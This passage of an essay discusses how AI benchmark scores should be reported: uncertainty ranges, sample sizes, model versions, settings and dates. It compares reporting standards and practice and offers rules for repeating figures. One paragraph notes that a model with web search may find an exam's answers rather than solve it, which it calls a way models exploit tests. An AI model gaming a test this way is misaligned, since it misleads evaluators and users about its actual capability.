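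*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a voluntary standard published by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in August 2025, is more specific but covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. Under the standard, a developer's report should include the number of questions, the exact model version, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then vouches for it in the report.

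The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum levels of independence, access and transparency for outside testers. It helps readers decide how far to trust whoever ran a test, but a tester can meet the standard and still publish a score without an uncertainty range.

The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* describes Evaluation Cards, a shared format in which the coalition collects published results. The coalition treats every result as a claim and every absent field as "a claim not made". A blank field for the number of attempts makes obvious an omission that readers might miss in an ordinary announcement.

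### Which rules bind anyone

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result comes from the model's ability and not from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can get the same result).

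That is a demanding standard for a headline number, but it applies to evaluations of systemic risk, so a company can still put a mathematics score in a launch announcement without a range. The European Commission comes closer to a rule for a single figure in its guidelines on training compute, where it asks for a documented method and an estimate accurate to within 30%. Those guidelines aren't legally binding either.

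| Standard | Written for | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 (draft) | Technical staff who run tests | Uncertainty, shared data, qualified claims | Voluntary |
| International Network's guidance | Outside testers | Standard errors or intervals, model version, settings | Voluntary |
| STREAM | Developers reporting chemical and biological tests | Uncertainty, number of runs and of questions | Voluntary |
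| AI 300-1 (draft) | Organisations documenting models and datasets | Intervals in an optional field | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Valid and reproducible evaluations | Voluntary to sign, but supports compliance with a binding law |

In July 2026, NIST published a draft template for public documents about AI models, AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It plans to propose the draft as an international standard. The template puts confidence intervals in a field about the stability of results. According to the draft, this information helps people judge whether performance claims are "stable enough to support deployment decisions". But the field is optional, so a developer could publish a score without an interval and still truthfully claim to follow the standard.

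The same draft does require an identifier for each version of a document. Claude Fable 5.1's score in OpenAI's launch table, for example, changed twice after publication. With version identifiers, a reader who had copied 87.8% could at least have seen that it came from an earlier version of the page.

### How much developers reported

The best evidence of actual practice comes from model reports that predate these rules. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM to grade the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped write STREAM. The reports came out between April and June 2025, before the standard, so the grades measure how far ordinary practice was from it, not whether companies followed it.

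Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. The documentation for individual tests was much less complete. Counting partial passes, the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the one in the Claude report met 11 of 23. The team had picked reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so most other developers probably disclosed less.

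All three companies used some version of a virology test. Google reported labelled confidence intervals but no human score for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported the human scores but no labelled intervals. Each company showed that its part was feasible to report, but none gave readers a complete record.

The o3 report also shows why the settings belong next to the score. OpenAI ran the virology test as multiple choice with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. SecureBio, which made the test, later used its harder recommended format, where a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

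A report can be complete and still contain a false number. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests themselves, and they cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Volkswagen could have filled in every field of a reporting form, but a good record would have told outsiders how to repeat the test, which is how such cheating comes to light.

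### Climate science and official statistics

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. The definitions are public and authors apply them consistently, but readers still misinterpret the terms.

In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed American volunteers sentences from an IPCC report. The volunteers typically took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, and having the IPCC's table of definitions hardly helped. Writing the numbers into the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought their answers closer to the intended meaning. A later study in 24 countries also found that this format worked better.

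The International AI Safety Report had the same problem when its list of key developments replaced an 80% success rate with "reliably". The IPCC experiments suggest that defining the word elsewhere in the document would not have fixed this, so the number has to be in the sentence itself.

The IPCC also reports the probability of a result separately from the quality of the evidence, which it grades from "very low" to "very high" confidence. AI reports could do the same. For example, they could put a "low confidence" label beside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 to show that many of the human times behind the estimate were guesses.

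The UK Statistics Authority polices how people use British official statistics, and AI has no equivalent. Producers of accredited statistics have a legal duty to follow a code of practice, and government guidance advises them to explain uncertainty alongside the main figures. The Authority also corrects politicians in public. In 2017 its chair wrote to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, about his claim that leaving the EU would give Britain control of £350 million a week. The claim mixed up gross and net payments. When a misleading AI figure appears in a company's launch table or a minister's letter, correcting it usually depends on a journalist or researcher noticing it.

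Physical measurement has the strictest reporting conventions. In one example, NIST gives the mass of a metal weight as 100.02147 grams, with a standard uncertainty of 0.35 milligrams. The last two digits of the mass line up with the two digits of the uncertainty, so the mass is only as precise as the measurement supports. NIST also states that the true mass lies within one standard uncertainty of the reported value with a confidence of about 68%, because some users would otherwise assume a confidence level, as readers do with the unlabelled error bars on AI charts.

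### A record that can travel with a number

Most of these standards have dozens of items, too many for a slide or a footnote. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), has a shorter list of takeaways, including the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system tested and the uncertainty. Anyone who wants to check or update a figure later also needs its date, the tester's name and a link that will still work.

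The table turns this into eight fields and applies them to a current number. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The middle column shows what can be worked out from that sentence and the exam's published size. The last column lists what someone compiling the record should still look up.

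| Field | Entry | To look up |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Share of exam questions answered correctly | Who or what graded the answers |
| Model | Claude Fable 5.2 | Exact version and host |
| Sample size | 2,500 questions in the full exam | Number of questions used |
| Benchmark version and date | Humanity's Last Exam, reported November 2026 | Original or corrected questions, and the date of the test |
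| Settings | With tools | Which tools, how much thinking, how many attempts |
| Range and what it covers | About 72.5% to 75.9%, covering sampling error only | Anthropic's own range, if it gives one |
| Tester | Anthropic, which also made the model | Any outside test |
| Permanent link | Anthropic's announcement | A dated archive copy |

The range assumes one attempt at each of 2,500 independent questions, which gives a standard error of 0.9 points. If Anthropic had used only the 668 questions that reviewers confirmed without changes, the margin would nearly double, from 1.7 points to 3.3. Readers therefore need the sample size and benchmark version to judge how precise the score is.

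Neither margin accounts for errors in the answer key, which may matter more. If 5% of the official answers were wrong and Fable 5.2 never gave those wrong answers, it would have solved 78% of the questions with correct official answers. That correction is more than twice the sampling margin, and in some subjects reviewers disputed far more than 5% of the answers.

A benchmark can have a strong reputation and still contain wrong answers. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked Humanity's Last Exam first among 158 benchmarks. The index gives higher scores to tests that separate models well, leave room for improvement and appear in many capable models' reports, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are right. Wrong answers may even raise a test's ranking, because they lower the best scores and make the test look further from saturation.

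The settings field also matters because a model with web search might find an exam's answers instead of working them out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists this among the ways models exploit tests, and suggests turning off internet access where a test doesn't need it. Anyone who cites 74.2% as evidence of expert knowledge should find out which tools the model had and what Anthropic did to keep it from finding the answers.

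The record also makes comparisons more reliable. OpenAI's September table listed the previous model, Claude Fable 5.1, at 65.0% with tools. Fable 5.2's gain of 9.2 points is far larger than the sampling error, which is about 2.5 points for the difference between two separate tests of this size. Fable 5.2 is clearly better at the exam if both models had the same tools, thinking effort and questions. Otherwise, some of the gain may come from those differences.

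A tester already has all this information, so filling in the record takes a few minutes. An outsider might need an hour, and some fields may stay blank. A blank field is still worth passing on, because the next reader then knows that nobody has confirmed, say, the number of attempts.

Few people will print all eight fields in a news story, but one sentence can include the most important ones: "In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, answered about 74% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly." The story can link to the rest.

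### Rules for people who repeat numbers

A reporting rule is most useful if it still works when the next person copies only half the sentence. Rules that change the number itself meet this standard better than rules that add something after it.

| Rule | Does it survive quotation? | Cost | Loss it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round to what the range supports | Yes | Harder to match with the source | Meaningless digits |
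| Give a count for a small test | Usually | Almost none | Missing sample size |
| Keep the success rate in the sentence | Often | A few words | Confusing 50% with 80% or "reliably" |
| Name the model and the date | Partly | A few words | Old figures presented as current |
| Give the range and what it covers | Less often | Space, and a little trust | Rankings based on chance |
| Cite the original | Not in speech or screenshots | Time to find and read it | Loss of every other detail |

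Nobody has tested these rules on AI figures, so the second column is a judgment based on the press-release studies and on how the numbers in government documents changed as people copied them.

**Rounding.** Whole percentages are enough for a score with a standard error of about a percentage point or more. "74.2%, with a standard error of 0.9 points" is fine because the reader can see how uncertain the last digit is. Without the error, "74%" is safer because readers can judge the precision only from the digits. Time horizons are much less precise, so one significant figure is usually enough. "About 5 hours" is a better summary of METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 than "4 hours 49 minutes".

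Rounding should come after any calculation. A three-year projection, for example, should start from METR's doubling time of 196 days, not from "seven months". Rounding can also make a model appear to reach a legal threshold. A compute estimate of 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ but rounds up to it. When an estimate is this close, it is better to say that it can't settle whether the model reaches the threshold.

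GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is better reported as "40 of 41 problems" than as "97.6%", assuming OpenAI used the 41 private problems. The count is about as short, and it lets readers see that the test was small and that one more mistake would have noticeably lowered the score. It is also hard to shorten without turning it back into a percentage. For a test with thousands of questions, a percentage is easier to read and the count adds little.

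**Success rates.** A writer can build the success rate into the claim, as in "has an even chance of finishing a software task that takes a person five hours". Cutting "has an even chance of" makes the sentence ungrammatical, whereas "has a time horizon of five hours (at 50% success)" still reads normally without the part in brackets. AISI put its 80% success rate and token limit in the same sentence as its 4.7-month doubling time, and Help Net Security quoted the whole sentence.

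**Dates.** A figure should carry the date of the test, if the source gives it, because a new article can make an old result look recent. Naming the model is a useful backup, because readers in 2028 will still know what a figure for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to, unlike a figure for "AI". If the benchmark has been corrected, as FrontierMath has, the figure should also carry the benchmark's version.

**Citing the original.** A link to the tester's own page lets readers who follow it recover the details lost as the number was repeated, though it doesn't help people who hear the number in a speech. The writer also needs to have read that page, because someone who takes the figure from a news story and cites the original unread can repeat the story's mistakes and make them look better sourced. Saving an archive copy takes another minute and protects against later changes to the page.

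**Wording.** Writers can also fix claims that contain no number. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) found that often more than 30% of papers at major AI conferences claim "state-of-the-art" results in their abstracts. Writers can instead call the leader "the model with the highest average score", which needs no new experiment and doesn't suggest that the model wins on most tasks.

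Researchers have known about such problems for years but have kept making the claims. Oh thinks individual authors can't change this alone, because a modest abstract competes with bolder ones, and wants conferences to set the rules. Company announcements have the same problem, since a developer that adds error bars when its rivals don't may look less certain of its own model. If a widely used leaderboard or a large customer asked every developer for the same record, no developer would be at a disadvantage for providing it.

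### Whether ranges give false comfort

One objection to these rules is that a range can make a bad number look scientific. The 1.7-point margin around Fable 5.2's score, for example, leaves out mistakes in the answer key. The AI 800-2 draft warns, in a passage that Princeton University quotes, that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format".

The objection is right about ranges with no explanation, and it justifies adding the words "at least." From "a margin of at least 2 points," readers can see that the real error may be larger, while "plus or minus 2 points" suggests that it isn't. Writers can also lead with the largest known problem instead of the one that is easiest to calculate. The largest problem is usually sampling error for a test of 41 problems, probably the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam, and the excluded research for DeepSeek's $5.6 million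 figure.

When no formula covers the main uncertainty, a tester can publish the results of several reasonable methods, as METR's Alexander Barry did for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. Such a list is far more informative than a warning that the estimate is uncertain, although it isn't a confidence interval and doesn't show which answer is most likely. Experiments also suggest that a vague warning reduces readers' trust more than a numerical range does.

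### Whether caveats let readers dismiss real trends

Conversely, readers may treat any uncertainty as a reason to ignore the result. Someone who doesn't want to believe in fast AI progress could see an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and decide that METR knows nothing.

A writer can prevent much of this by adding what the range rules out, so readers can see that the improvement is clear even though the exact level is uncertain. Even the bottom of that interval, 5.3 hours, is well above METR's revised estimate of about 3.6 hours for GPT-5, released the summer before. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score would still have risen by about 80 points in 14 months if Astra's true success rate were at the bottom of its range, 87%.

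Reporting uncertainty takes more than copying an interval, because the writer has to know which conclusion the reader is likely to draw and say so when the range rules out very little. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's progress ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR had further evidence for its estimate of about two, but a writer who has only the published index should say that it is evidence of faster progress but doesn't establish how much faster.
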